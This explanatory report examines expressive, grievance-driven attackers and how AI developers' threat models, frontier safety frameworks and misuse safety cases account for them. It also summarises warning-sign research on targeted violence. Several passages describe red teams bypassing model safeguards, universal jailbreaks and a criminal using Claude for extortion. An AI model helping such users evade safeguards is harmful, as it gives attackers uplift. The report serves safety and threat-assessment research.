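# Expressive and grievance-driven attackers who use AI tools: threat models, warning signs and the limits of deterrence

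## Expressive attackers and threat models: the terms and the question

An expressive attacker is someone for whom the violence, or the message it sends, is the main reward. He may want to vent rage, settle a grievance, become notorious or die violently. A strategic attacker uses violence as a means to a further goal and weighs its drawbacks against that goal. This distinction comes from the psychology and criminology of the 1960s. It now matters to the companies that run AI chatbots and the governments that regulate them, because both have to decide whom their safeguards should stop. A measure that works on a calculating criminal may do nothing to stop someone who does not expect to survive the attack.

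The ransomware gang Hunters International was highly calculating, although its crimes were not violent. It locked companies' files, demanded money for the key, and claimed 307 victims from October 2023 on. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware* (2025) reports that in November 2024 the gang's leaders told their partners that the business had become risky and unprofitable, and put part of the blame on government action. According to ITPro, they called it "unpromising, low-converting, and extremely risky". The gang announced in July 2025 that it was closing, but analysts at the security firm Group-IB believe that the same people run World Leaks, which steals data and threatens to publish it but does not lock the victim's files. Less than three weeks after the planned switch to the new project, an administrator told partners that file-locking would resume because the project had "many bugs". The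 gang thus changed its product rather than stopping when the old one became too risky and unprofitable. A threat of punishment is meant to make crime less worthwhile in the same way.

A student who brings a gun to school and expects to die there has little reason to fear such a threat. Peterson, Densley and Erickson (2021), in *Presence of Armed School Officials and Fatal and Nonfatal Gunshot Injuries*, examined 133 shootings and attempted shootings at US schools between 1980 and 2019. An armed guard was present in 29 of the 123 cases with that information. After adjusting for weapons, school type and several other factors, they found no significant difference in injuries, but the death rate was nearly three times as high where a guard was present. They note that many school shooters are suicidal and intend to die in the act, so an armed officer may attract them. The study cannot show that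 guards deter nobody, because its data don't include students who never attempted a shooting because of a guard. Schools that hire guards may also have faced a higher risk to begin with.

Not every school shooter wants to die. *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* covers 188 US school shootings from 1997 to 2013. In these, 18% of the shooters killed themselves, rising to 23% where at least one other person died. *Examining differences between mass, multiple, and single-victim homicides to inform prevention* reports that nearly a third of the mass homicides in US violent-death records ended in the killer's suicide. Suicide is a rough measure of whether attackers expected to die, because it misses those who counted on the police to kill them and includes some who decided only at the end. Still, students who expect to die are probably a minority of the people who fire guns in schools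 and a larger share of those who carry out the deadliest attacks.

### Basic terms

A threat model describes who might cause harm, why, with what means and by what steps. Designers use it to choose safeguards. An AI developer worried about a trained team looking for a weapon will focus on withholding rare technical knowledge. A furious nineteen-year-old who already owns a gun needs little of that knowledge, so a developer worried about him has to focus on noticing him.

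Uplift is the added ability to cause harm that a person gets from an AI system, beyond what other sources already give. An answer found in any library book gives no uplift, even if the question is disturbing. The term covers only ability, and Michael Varga, a former counterintelligence agent, thinks this leaves out a good deal. In HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention*, he argues that frameworks built to catch malicious people using AI as a tool will miss a lonely or humiliated user whose anger hardens over a long conversation. No recruiter is involved, and the user may have started without a plan. Varga sells a detection product, and the article offers his opinion without data. Still, a chatbot could in principle make an attack more likely by changing what a user wants without adding to what he can do.

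A grievance is a perceived wrong, personal or political, that the attacker blames on a person, group or society. Personal and political grievances tend to reinforce each other. *Lone-Actor Terrorism In The Age Of Relational Machines* draws on an account by the researchers Hamm and Spaaij, in which the attacker first suffers a private failure and only then finds an ideology that recasts it as collective injustice and supplies someone to blame.

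Targeted violence is planned violence against a chosen person, place or group, as opposed to a sudden fight. A lone actor is an attacker who plans and acts without direction from a group. Spaaij's narrower definition of a lone-actor terrorist also requires a political motive and an extremist ideology. "Lone" means only that no group directs the attacker, and most such people still have weak ties to extremist circles, often online.

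Deterrence by punishment means discouraging an act by threatening a penalty for it, such as a prison sentence. Deterrence by denial means discouraging an act by making it harder or less likely to succeed, as a locked door does.

### Where the distinction comes from

Anderson and Huesmann (2003), in *Human Aggression*, trace the label "hostile" aggression to the psychologist Feshbach in 1964. In the traditional account, hostile aggression is an angry, unplanned response to provocation, and its ultimate aim is to hurt the victim. Instrumental aggression is cold and premeditated, and serves another goal, such as money. "Expressive" is another name for hostile aggression. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Some Things Psychologists Think They Know About Aggression and Violence* lists it as a synonym of "impulsive", "irritable" and "angry". Treating these words as synonyms causes problems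 later, because it combines a motive, an emotion and a lack of planning in one term.

The criminologist William Chambliss applied the idea to law in 1967 to explain why legal sanctions seem to deter some offences better than others. *Deterrence of Crime*, a 1970s monograph by Thomas and Williams, describes his scheme. An offence is instrumental if it is a means to an end, like most property crime, and expressive if it is an end in itself, like many crimes of passion. Chambliss also separated offenders by how committed they were to crime as a way of life. He concluded that, at either level of commitment, punishment is more likely to deter instrumental offences than expressive ones.

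Thomas and Williams kept the scheme but changed what commitment means. For them it is the offender's emotional bond to the act, the priority he gives it over his alternatives, and its place in his idea of himself. A murderer with no criminal career can be highly committed in this sense. From the hardest to deter to the easiest, their order runs:

- expressive acts with high commitment
- instrumental acts with high commitment
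- expressive acts with low commitment
- instrumental acts with low commitment

An attacker's commitment affects how hard he is to deter more than his expressiveness does. A professional thief should be harder to deter than someone with a passing expressive impulse. A person who has built his identity around a coming attack ranks highest in both commitment and expressiveness.

Their test of the theory was modest. They lacked data on commitment, so they ranked six crimes by expressiveness alone. They based the ranking on the judgments of 100 undergraduates, some colleagues and earlier writers, and it put homicide and assault at the expressive end. They compared this ranking with four studies of how closely a higher chance of prison went with a lower rate of each crime. In three of the studies, the more expressive crimes showed less deterrence, with rank correlations of −0.64, −0.64 and −0.76.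 The fourth showed essentially no correlation (−0.04).

The result fits Chambliss's idea but is weak evidence for it, partly because it covers only six crimes. Analysts also divide the number of crimes known to the police by population to get the crime rate, and divide prison admissions by that same number to get the chance of prison. Any miscount therefore pushes the two figures in opposite directions, which looks like deterrence. Homicide is the hardest crime to hide, as Anderson and Huesmann note, so this false signal should be weakest for homicide, which is also where the theory predicts the least deterrence.

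### The case against two types

Some psychologists wanted to drop the distinction altogether. Bushman and Anderson (2001) argued for this in *Is It Time to Pull the Plug on the Hostile Versus Instrumental Aggression Dichotomy?* for two main reasons. They said the dichotomy confuses why a person attacks with whether he thinks automatically or deliberately, and that it has no room for an act with several motives.

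They fixed this by separating immediate goals from ultimate ones. As Anderson and Bushman (2002) explain in *Human Aggression*, a robber and a man who beats up an enemy both intend harm at the moment of the act, but the robber's ultimate goal is usually profit, while the other man's is usually the harm itself. Anderson and Huesmann later replaced the two types with four scales: how much anger is present, how automatic the act is, how far the ultimate aim is to harm the victim rather than benefit the attacker, and how far the attacker considered the consequences. Someone can be at the far end of more than one scale, and they observe that some angry outbursts appear to be coldly calculated.

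Some planned attacks fit neither of the old types. A student who hates his classmates, spends months preparing to kill them and expects to die is too deliberate for the hostile type and has too little to gain for the instrumental type. The four scales can describe him. So can social interaction theory, which Anderson and Bushman review. It treats the aggressor as a decision-maker who weighs the possible rewards and drawbacks of an act and how likely each is. The rewards can include retribution for a perceived wrong or a reputation for toughness, so on this view notoriety is a reward too, much as money is for a gang.

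The opposite error is to assume that anyone with an expressive motive is indifferent to punishment. Pecino-Latorre, Pérez-Fuentes and colleagues (2019), in *Expressiveness and Instrumentality of Crime Scene Behavior in Spanish Homicides*, sorted 448 solved killings in Spain and classed almost 95% as expressive. Most followed the textbook pattern of a quarrel between people who knew each other, with whatever weapon was at hand. But in one expressive subtype the killers hid or moved the body, or staged the scene. People who do that care about being caught, at least once the deed is done. (The sample left out killings with more than one victim, so it contains no mass attacks.)

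"Expressive" is still a useful word if it describes only what the attacker values and leaves open whether he reasons. An expressive attacker may compare targets, wait for a date that means something to him, or give up a plan that looks likely to fail. Denial may therefore influence him even when the threat of prison does not. Berkowitz, another psychologist of aggression, held that instrumental and expressive aggression call for different methods of control. That seems right, but by "expressive" he meant impulsive, and advice for controlling anger will not transfer directly to someone who plans an attack over six months.

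### The people in question

Five groups come up repeatedly in work on targeted violence. They overlap, and some fit the definition of an expressive attacker better than others.

- School and workplace attackers usually turn on an institution they know. Among the school perpetrators whom Peterson and colleagues studied, 70% were current students and 15% former ones.
- Lone-actor terrorists attack in the name of a cause. The cause is a goal beyond the violence, which makes them partly strategic, but one who is ready to die for it is no easier to threaten.
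- People with a fixation on a public figure pursue a politician, performer or executive, sometimes for years, often over a private claim that nobody else recognises. Most never attack anyone.
- Attackers in a delusional state act on false beliefs that arise from illness, for example that a neighbour is poisoning them. Such a person may think he is defending himself.
- "Nihilistic violent extremists" is a label that US authorities have used since 2025 for people who commit crimes out of hatred for society at large and a wish to see it collapse. Some belong to online networks in which violence earns status.

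A delusional attacker who kills to stop an imagined poisoner is using violence as a means, so by the strict definition he is not expressive. But prison matters little to him compared with the danger he believes he is in. A terrorist who plans to die also uses violence as a means and has little reason to fear punishment, while the Spanish killer who hides the body is expressive but afraid of arrest. What an attacker wants is therefore separate from whether he fears loss, and safeguards that rely on a threat depend on that fear.

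### A question that evidence can answer

The suspicion behind this report is that threat models for AI misuse give too much weight to strategic, deterrable adversaries. That is hard to test as stated, but easier when split into two questions: which safeguards work only against an adversary who fears loss, and what share of the harm comes from people who do not fear it?

The question for any safeguard is whether it would still work on a user who expects to be dead or in prison tomorrow. A warning that the company may report him to the police probably would not. Refusing to answer or alerting someone who can step in does not depend on what he fears. Closing his account would mean nothing to him as a penalty, but it would take the tool away.

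The share of harm that expressive attackers cause depends heavily on what one counts. In the Spanish data, nearly all the killings are expressive. In the United States, according to figures in *The only friend I had was my gun*, mass shootings with four or more dead make up about 1% of gun violence, and about a quarter of them happen at schools, so school massacres are roughly 0.25% of the total. Neither figure answers the question about AI. Most of the Spanish killings were sudden, which left little time to consult a chatbot. The relevant harm is harm that someone planned, or came to want, over a period in which an AI system could have made a difference. That rules out most homicides and leaves targeted attacks, which are rare and sometimes very deadly.

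It also leaves a great deal of fraud and extortion by people like the members of Hunters International, who do fear loss and mostly cause financial damage. Deterrable criminals could easily account for most misuse cases but only a minority of deaths.

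## How AI developers and regulators describe the attacker

The largest AI developers publish documents that list which model abilities would call for stronger safeguards. These documents are the closest thing the industry has to public threat models. In them, the developers describe dangerous users mainly by their training, money and organisation, and pay very little attention to motive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI still uses its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded under that framework that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

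| Developer | Who misuses the model | Harm that counts | Where motive comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree; for new kinds of weapon, a well-funded expert team | The most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to global stability | Nowhere in the weapons thresholds |
| OpenAI | "Novices" with basic relevant training; for the most dangerous new weapons, experts | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only in examples (hackers, terrorists) and in rules for trusted users |
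| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Severe" harm, with no number; since April 2026 also "significant but not severe" harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | Indirectly, through the record of past attempts at misuse |

Anthropic has changed its description of the more capable attacker. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could help "moderately resourced state programs", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The current threshold for new chemical and biological weapons refers to a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. Anthropic explains in a footnote that it means teams that actual attackers could realistically have. This is a judgment about which attackers exist and what they can do, and it doesn't address their motives.

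Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to repair. A shooting fails at least two of these conditions, because it kills too few people to count as severe and nobody needs AI to commit one. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework in 2025, because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that persuasion partly needs a society-wide response, but denies that this excuses OpenAI. Google keeps a threshold for "harmful manipulation", which it calls exploratory.

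Regulators use similar categories. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show they comply with the AI Act, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. It doesn't specify a number of deaths, but it does include motive in a long list of factors for developers to consider, along with the number and capacity of malicious actors. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by an expert group led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts malicious use by type of harm, from crime and manipulation to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

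California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a much lower threshold for harm than OpenAI does. The threshold is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. But the Act covers only certain ways of causing that harm, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, so ordinary advice to a gunman would fall outside it even if he shot more than 50 people. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May on how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as its foundation.

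Testers also describe attackers by skill and organisation. When the UK AI Security Institute measured how far 14 language models would help with fraud, it used three attacker profiles: non-technical individuals, technically skilled individuals, and organised groups. These profiles make sense for fraud, where nearly every attacker wants money, but an angry loner and a patient extremist could fit the same profile and behave very differently.

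Studies of novice uplift have a related difficulty, because they could understate how far a committed novice gets. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, 38 novices made 101 attempts at hacking tasks in eight scenarios, and those with AI-written code got an average of 0.88 steps further than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). The researchers gave the participants their goal, and a volunteer may give up on a tedious task sooner than someone who has hated his former employer for a year.

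### A safety case for misuse, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot give dangerous help, so the argument does not depend on the attacker's motive. In the second kind, which is needed once the model can give such help, the developer has to argue that its safeguards are good enough.

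In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) make an argument of the second kind for an imaginary developer. Their attacker is a novice, or "lone wolf", with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. They count an attempt only if the attacker spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The method is meant for any threat, but several of their examples involve novices who develop pathogens.

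The developer first asks experts to write a set of harmful requests like those a real attacker would make. It then hires a red team to try to get the model to answer those requests despite the safeguards, and plots a curve of how many hours of effort it takes to get a given number of answers. The red team should be more skilled than the novices it stands in for, and the developer pays it large sums for success as a rough substitute for an attacker's commitment.

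The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for weaknesses. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when the system would have banned them and adds time to their scores, so the final estimate treats a ban as a delay. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account, and experts adjust that figure for illegal methods the team can't use.

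Next the developer turns time into risk:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral is the average chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. Experts estimate *a*, *D* and f(t) by judgment. The developer calculates the risk without the AI model and then with the guarded model, and the difference is the uplift.

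The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose an attacker needs *r* answers, would make *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, and takes *E(r)* days to evade the safeguards for all *r* answers. He then needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the chance of success he would have reached in r/Q days without safeguards.

How much safeguards reduce risk by slowing attackers down depends on how patient the attackers are. In a hypothetical case, an attacker needs 100 answers, which take 20 days to get without safeguards and 80 days with them. Assume that nobody can succeed without all 100 answers and that everyone who gets them is equally likely to succeed. If 50 out of 100 attackers would keep going for 20 days but only 10 would keep going for 80, the safeguards cut the risk by 80%. If 45 of those 50 would keep going for 80 days, they cut it by only 10%.

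Motive therefore enters the model through f(t), which Clymer and colleagues call "willingness to pay". They don't ask why some people are more persistent than others, but commitment, in Thomas and Williams's sense, is one likely reason. An expert who pictures bored amateurs will draw a very different curve from one who pictures a man who has built his identity around an attack. More patience doesn't always mean more uplift, because a patient attacker also gets further without AI, and the model subtracts that progress.

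The formula does not account for fear of punishment. The hypothetical developer reports the worst users to the police, but neither the threat of arrest nor an actual arrest lowers the risk estimate. The safeguards lower it only by requiring more time than some attackers are willing to spend. This is deterrence by denial, and it can work on someone who expects to die if he runs out of patience or gives up on the plan.

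Several assumptions fit a would-be weapon-maker better than other attackers. Clymer and colleagues state openly that some of their assumptions are false, and argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. Two of them matter a good deal here:

- The number of attempts each year is fixed. AI neither creates attackers nor talks anyone out of attacking.
- AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Encouragement, flattery and company count for nothing.

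The formula uses the same *a* for the world with AI and the world without it, but *a* would be higher with AI if long conversations with a chatbot made some users more likely to attack. A cautious guess at *a* doesn't fix this, because the same value multiplies both terms of the subtraction. The developer would need two separate estimates, and it would be very hard to estimate how many attackers a chatbot creates or dissuades.

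Clymer and colleagues also simulated what would happen if someone published a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model answer any request as if it had no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit, so a promise to fix such problems within one month was enough. The developer has that much time only because the two-week minimum makes attempts slow. The researchers acknowledge that a month would be too long if a user could do large-scale harm within days, and that this kind of argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests. They leave fast threats to future work.

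An attack on a school or an office might need only a few requests, or none. The safety case is reasonable for the danger it was designed for, but a low number from it is not an estimate of the risk from violent users in general.

### The attackers in the companies' threat reports

The developers also publish reports on misuse they have found and stopped, and these describe different attackers. OpenAI's reports mostly cover covert influence campaigns, scams and state-linked hackers. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes a criminal who used its model Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, North Korean workers who obtained remote jobs under false identities, and a seller of ransomware. These people want money, secrets or political influence. Most have something to lose, and many are part of an organisation.

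The threat reports are good evidence that organised misuse happens, but they can't reliably show how common each type of attacker is, or that violent loners rarely use chatbots. An influence campaign or a fraud ring may leave many linked accounts and repeated tactics, which investigators can trace and describe to warn other companies. A lone user with a grievance leaves one account, possibly with very few alarming messages. The company also has reasons not to publicise his case, including his privacy and any police investigation.

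Records of misuse may influence what a company prepares for. Google allows its assessors to require stronger or weaker safeguards depending on how often people have tried to misuse models of a given ability. If a type of attacker seldom appears in the records because nobody has a good way to detect them, assessors could wrongly conclude that such attackers are rare.

### Do these threat models miss the committed amateur?

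A man with no scientific training and little money might intend to kill five people. His attack would be far too small to meet OpenAI's threshold or Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe. An evening of planning would not count as an "attempt" in the safety case, but if he planned for six months, he might persist through the delays meant to make him give up. If a chatbot helped him decide to attack, a formula with a fixed number of attackers would not include that contribution.

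Critics who think that developers overlook such people can also argue that thresholds influence where developers spend money and staff time. A developer whose model crosses a threshold has to test its safeguards and defend them in writing, but none of the three companies' frameworks requires a comparable argument about a user who wants to stab a classmate. On this view, developers have studied the rare attacker who wants a pathogen far more carefully than the more common one who already has a knife. Varga's warning in HSToday about users whose anger hardens in conversation is consistent with this criticism.

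There are good reasons to leave motive out, though developers may not have had them all in mind. A company can test what a model can do, but it can't test what millions of strangers want, and users with bad intentions can lie. A refusal that works against a novice works whether he is a jihadist, a bankrupt farmer or a teenager seeking fame, and it also works against motives no analyst has thought of yet. A threshold based on motive would need constant revision and would still miss people.

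Threat models based on novice uplift also fit the expressive attacker better than critics acknowledge. States and professional gangs already have expertise, so a developer worried mainly about them would set its thresholds at expert level. All three companies have a threshold for people of modest skill or resources, and Clymer and colleagues treat "novice" and "lone wolf" as the same thing. These descriptions come close to someone who acts alone out of rage, without a laboratory or training. The companies also don't assume that he fears prison. OpenAI's listed safeguards include refusals, monitoring that stops harmful use in time, and limits on who gets access, none of which relies on the threat of punishment.

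The companies can also answer that a framework for catastrophes was never meant to cover every harm. OpenAI notes that its wider safety work deals with many harms below the framework's threshold, which it set high so that the worst risks would get enough attention. Anthropic leaves other harms to its Usage Policy, the rules that users must follow. Covering every kind of violence in one framework might make a company worse at preventing pandemics without making it any better at preventing shootings.

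This reply is convincing for weapons of mass destruction. Developers mostly have not built their catastrophe frameworks around a calculating enemy who fears punishment. They could still underestimate an attacker's patience, but they can deal with that by assuming more of it or by aiming for safeguards that hold however long an attacker tries.

The reply is much weaker for ordinary violence, since a man who already has a gun may need no uplift. "Novice uplift" covers him only if he wants a weapon that he can't make by himself. Otherwise his case falls under the companies' rules on violent users and their enforcement of those rules. These measures may work well, but the frameworks don't require companies to show that with the kind of evidence they would need for safeguards against biological weapons.

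Google slightly expanded its coverage of less extreme harms in April 2026, when it added its tier for "significant but not severe" harm. This tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and a separate one covers AI systems that might undermine human control, but neither covers attacks with guns or knives. Still, the change shows that a developer can set a lower threshold with lighter requirements.

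Goldstein and Sastry, in *The PPOu Framework*, describe current methods for assessing malicious use as fragmented, and write that it is often unclear whether people misjudge how likely and how severe it is. They think the work needs expertise from more disciplines. A capability test can establish that a novice could complete a harmful task, but to estimate how many novices will try, and for how long, a developer needs to understand how people behave. Psychologists and criminologists could help, since they have studied violent people for decades.

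### When AI is the grievance

The attackers described so far use AI, but people can also attack because of AI, in which case a chatbot's safeguards may play no part. Two incidents in the United States, within a few days of each other in April 2026, raised this possibility.

In Indianapolis, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of a city councilman who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Four days later, in San Francisco, a 20-year-old allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive. According to the federal complaint, he then walked to the company's headquarters and told security staff that he meant to burn the building and kill anyone inside. Investigators recovered writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction.

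HSToday puts violence of this kind in a separate category from AI as a tool and AI as an influence on a user's thinking. Varga cautions that the two incidents don't prove that a movement exists, and that people can object to data centres, surveillance or job losses without being extremists. He worries when objectors become hostile towards particular people they hold responsible.

There is also an argument that AI could produce more grievances of this kind than earlier technologies did. A worker may lose his job to an automated system although no manager singled him out. A program may reject a claim for benefits under rules that its designers wrote months earlier, without knowing anything about the claimant. In both cases someone is harmed and can't find anyone who decided to harm him. His anger may then settle on a visible target, such as an executive, a local politician or a data centre.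 On this account, AI changes the conditions in which political violence arises even if no attacker uses it, and research that treats AI only as a tool for attackers will miss the change.

The argument is plausible, but the two incidents don't support it very well. If it is right, people who can't tell who harmed them will pick a substitute target. The councilman had backed the data centre, and OpenAI is racing to build advanced AI, so neither attacker needed a substitute. Both incidents look more like older political violence, in which someone attacks a person for a decision they openly made. If the allegations are true, the San Francisco suspect may also have been strategic in part, since someone who believes that AI will kill everyone has a goal beyond the violence. Better evidence would be an attack by someone who had lost a job or a benefit to an automated system and chose a target with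 no part in that decision.

Insiders are a harder case for developers because an employee who comes to believe that his company is endangering the world has both a grievance and access to its systems. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models show that even malicious staff with the highest access, up to the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough for now to deal with insiders who might misuse its models' abilities in weapons, hacking or manipulation. However, a background check can't detect a grievance that an employee develops after he is hired.

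In the terms of the safety case, resentment of AI could increase the number of people who want to attack. Some of them would never use a chatbot, so protection against them has to come from somewhere other than the model. Even if a developer reduced uplift to zero, its staff, or a councilman who voted for its data centre, would still need protection.

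## From grievance to attack, and the warning signs on the way

People who plan an attack usually leave signs that others can notice. Threat assessment, the practice of judging whether a person is moving toward violence and managing the risk, depends on these signs. Its standard framework is the pathway model, which grew out of American research in the 1990s on attacks against public figures. Calhoun and Weston published a well-known version in 2003 with six stages: grievance, violent ideation (coming to see violence as an answer), research and planning, preparation, probing the target's defences, and attack. Most people who feel wronged never get past the first stage.

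Researchers now apply the model well beyond assassins. According to *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, terrorist attacks almost always come at the end of such a pathway. *From violent lone-actor types to lone-actor grievance-fueled violence* cites evidence that lone-actor terrorists, school shooters and workplace attackers develop through similar social and psychological processes. If so, the same warning signs should be useful for most of the groups that worry AI developers, whatever cause the attacker claims.

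Much of the evidence comes from two US government studies. One is the FBI's *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), which examined 63 people who opened fire in public places between 2000 and 2013. The researchers started with 160 incidents, left out fights that had escalated, and kept cases with police files detailed enough to answer 104 questions about the shooter's life. Two researchers coded each file separately and a third checked their work. The 63 cases were deadlier on average than the 97 left out, and more of them ended in the shooter's suicide.

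The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks by 180 people between 2016 and 2020. It includes attacks with any kind of weapon, as long as they harmed at least three people besides the attacker. This sample is larger and more recent, but it relies on open sources, which tend to be less detailed than police files.

### What others can see at each stage

Grievances are easy to notice but hard to act on, because spouses and colleagues hear complaints all the time from people who never hurt anyone. Silver and colleagues identified a main grievance for 50 of the 63 shooters they studied, and it was usually personal. Twenty-one shooters resented something another person had done to them, and ten resented something an employer had done. Ideology and hatred of a group together accounted for less than 7% of cases. Fixation, when a complaint crowds out the rest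 of someone's life, is a more worrying sign than a grievance alone. *Understanding the role of grievance and fixation in lone actor violence* treats motives as complex whether or not the law would call the resulting attack terrorism.

Violent ideation happens mostly in private. Others learn of it if the person talks, writes or shows an unusual interest in violence. About a fifth of the attackers the Secret Service studied had shown such an interest, for example by repeatedly watching footage of beheadings or writing songs with violent themes.

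Planning is also hard to see from outside. The FBI researchers found some evidence of it in every case, but some of that evidence came from journals and hard drives that other people probably could not have seen beforehand. For only 34 shooters could they estimate how long the planning had lasted, and 26 of these had planned for at least a week. Lone-actor terrorists, however, seem to be careless at this stage. *Lone Actor Terrorist Attack Planning and Preparation*, a study of 55 of them by Schuurman, Bakker and colleagues, found that they were generally poor at keeping their plans secret.

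Preparation, which the FBI study defines as getting the means for the attack, is more visible because it involves shops, deliveries and money. But among the shooters whose preparation time Silver and colleagues could determine, more than half had spent a week or less on it, well short of the two-week minimum in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. Preparation can also look ordinary. Twenty-five of the 63 shooters legally bought a gun for the attack, and another 22 already owned one.

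The mother of the man accused of killing 23 people at a superstore in El Paso, Texas, in 2019 had called the local police about him before the attack, according to the family's lawyers. She called days after he bought a rifle because she worried about his age, maturity and inexperience with guns. An officer asked whether he was suicidal or had made threats. She said no, and the officer explained that he owned the gun legally. The officer did not ask for her name or her son's, and the police did nothing further.

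Probing means testing or getting past whatever protects the target. An employee who walks through an office entrance every day will not attract the attention that a stranger filming it might. In the FBI study, 46 of the 63 shooters had a known connection to the place they attacked, and only nine approached or watched their target beforehand. Those without a connection were more likely to do so. In the Secret Service's more recent sample, though, the attacker had no known link to the location in just over half of the attacks.

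The signs can become unmistakable shortly before an attack. Eighteen of the attackers the Secret Service studied performed final acts, such as giving away their possessions or transferring a house to relatives. One attacker told friends online that he would kill his father and start a school attack the next day. Two and a half hours before the attack, he told them exactly when he would leave home.

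The clearest signs therefore tend to come when little time is left to respond. For 107 of the 180 attackers, someone could have noticed a first sign more than a year before the attack, but a change of mood or an angry remark that early could have many explanations. Thirty-six attackers alarmed someone or made a concerning statement within two hours of the attack.

### Leakage is different from a threat

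Leakage means telling a third party, on purpose or not, of an intent to harm a target. Meloy and O'Toole set out the concept for threat assessors in 2011. A man who tells a colleague that he is going to shoot their manager has leaked his intent, whereas saying it to the manager would be a direct threat.

Threatening someone and attacking them often serve different purposes. A written threat usually brings police and extra security, which someone who means to attack has reason to avoid. Forty of the shooters in the FBI study had a particular target, and 22 of those 40 had threatened or confronted that target beforehand. Nearly all of these threats and confrontations took place in person, and only three shooters threatened anyone in writing or electronically. Silver and colleagues warn assessors not to be reassured when there is no threat, and not to treat a threat as proof of danger.

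Some researchers use a broader term, "leaking", for any statement or action that reveals a person's violent fantasies, plans or interest in earlier attacks. According to *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of warning signs before people kill their partners, such behaviour counts as leaking only if people who might disapprove of the attack can observe it while they still have time to intervene.

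Definitions like these affect how common leakage appears to be. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) is the largest of the main studies of leakage among mass shooters. It comes from the research group that studied armed guards in schools, and it used public records on 170 people who carried out US shootings with at least four deaths.

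| Study | Attackers | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver and colleagues | 63 active shooters, 2000–2013 | Clues to violent intent, including hints and boasts, given to a third party | 56% |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 mass shooters, 1966–2019 | An intent to do harm, communicated to a third party | 46% |
| U.S. Secret Service | 180 mass attackers, 2016–2020 | Any threatening or otherwise concerning communication | 66% |
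| U.S. Secret Service | The same 180 | A direct or indirect threat to harm others | 42% |

Young attackers are more likely to leak. In the FBI study, seven of the eight shooters under 18 did so, compared with about half of the adults. Peterson and colleagues found leakage in 12 of 13 shootings at schools below college level.

Few attackers reveal a plan. Of the 170 mass shooters, 35 (about 21%) had told someone they intended a shooting, and another 44 had spoken of violence more generally. In the Secret Service's sample, 41 attackers had threatened the person or group they later attacked. Sixteen of them had mentioned a place and 14 a time. Police or companies that wait for a named target, a place and a date will miss most attackers who speak beforehand.

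*Bombing Alone* (Gill, Horgan and Deckert, 2014) studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found no uniform profile. Many, but not all, were socially isolated. According to a summary of the paper, other people generally knew about their extreme beliefs and, in some cases, possibly about their violent intentions.

### Who hears, and what they do about it

Attackers mostly confide in ordinary people. Of the 79 mass shooters in Peterson and colleagues' data who leaked their intent, 15 told a colleague or boss, 14 a wife or girlfriend, and five a bartender or waitress. Only three told a mental health professional and two told the police. Two-thirds of the 79 spoke in person. The Secret Service found that people only slightly connected to the attacker, such as bystanders, officials or members of an online community, had seen concerning communications about as often as family members.

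People who noticed warning signs usually tried to deal with them themselves. In 83% of the FBI cases, someone who noticed a concerning behaviour raised it with the future shooter, and in 54% at least one person did nothing. Someone reported a concern to the police in 41% of cases, but no bystander reported leakage. Family and friends are the most likely to notice a change, but loyalty or disbelief can keep them quiet. Of the 180 attackers the Secret Service studied, 39 showed behaviour that plainly called for a response, such as threats or violence, but that no one in a position to act ever learned about.

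These figures probably exaggerate how often warnings fail, because a study of completed attacks leaves out every case in which a friend called the police and they stopped the plan. Studies of averted plots have the opposite bias. In its 2021 study of averted school attacks, the Secret Service found that 82% of the plots were discovered because someone spoke up about a concerning communication. If a student dropped a plot that nobody had reported, it would appear in neither kind of study. We therefore don't know what proportion of leaks lead to a report, or what proportion of reports prevent an attack.

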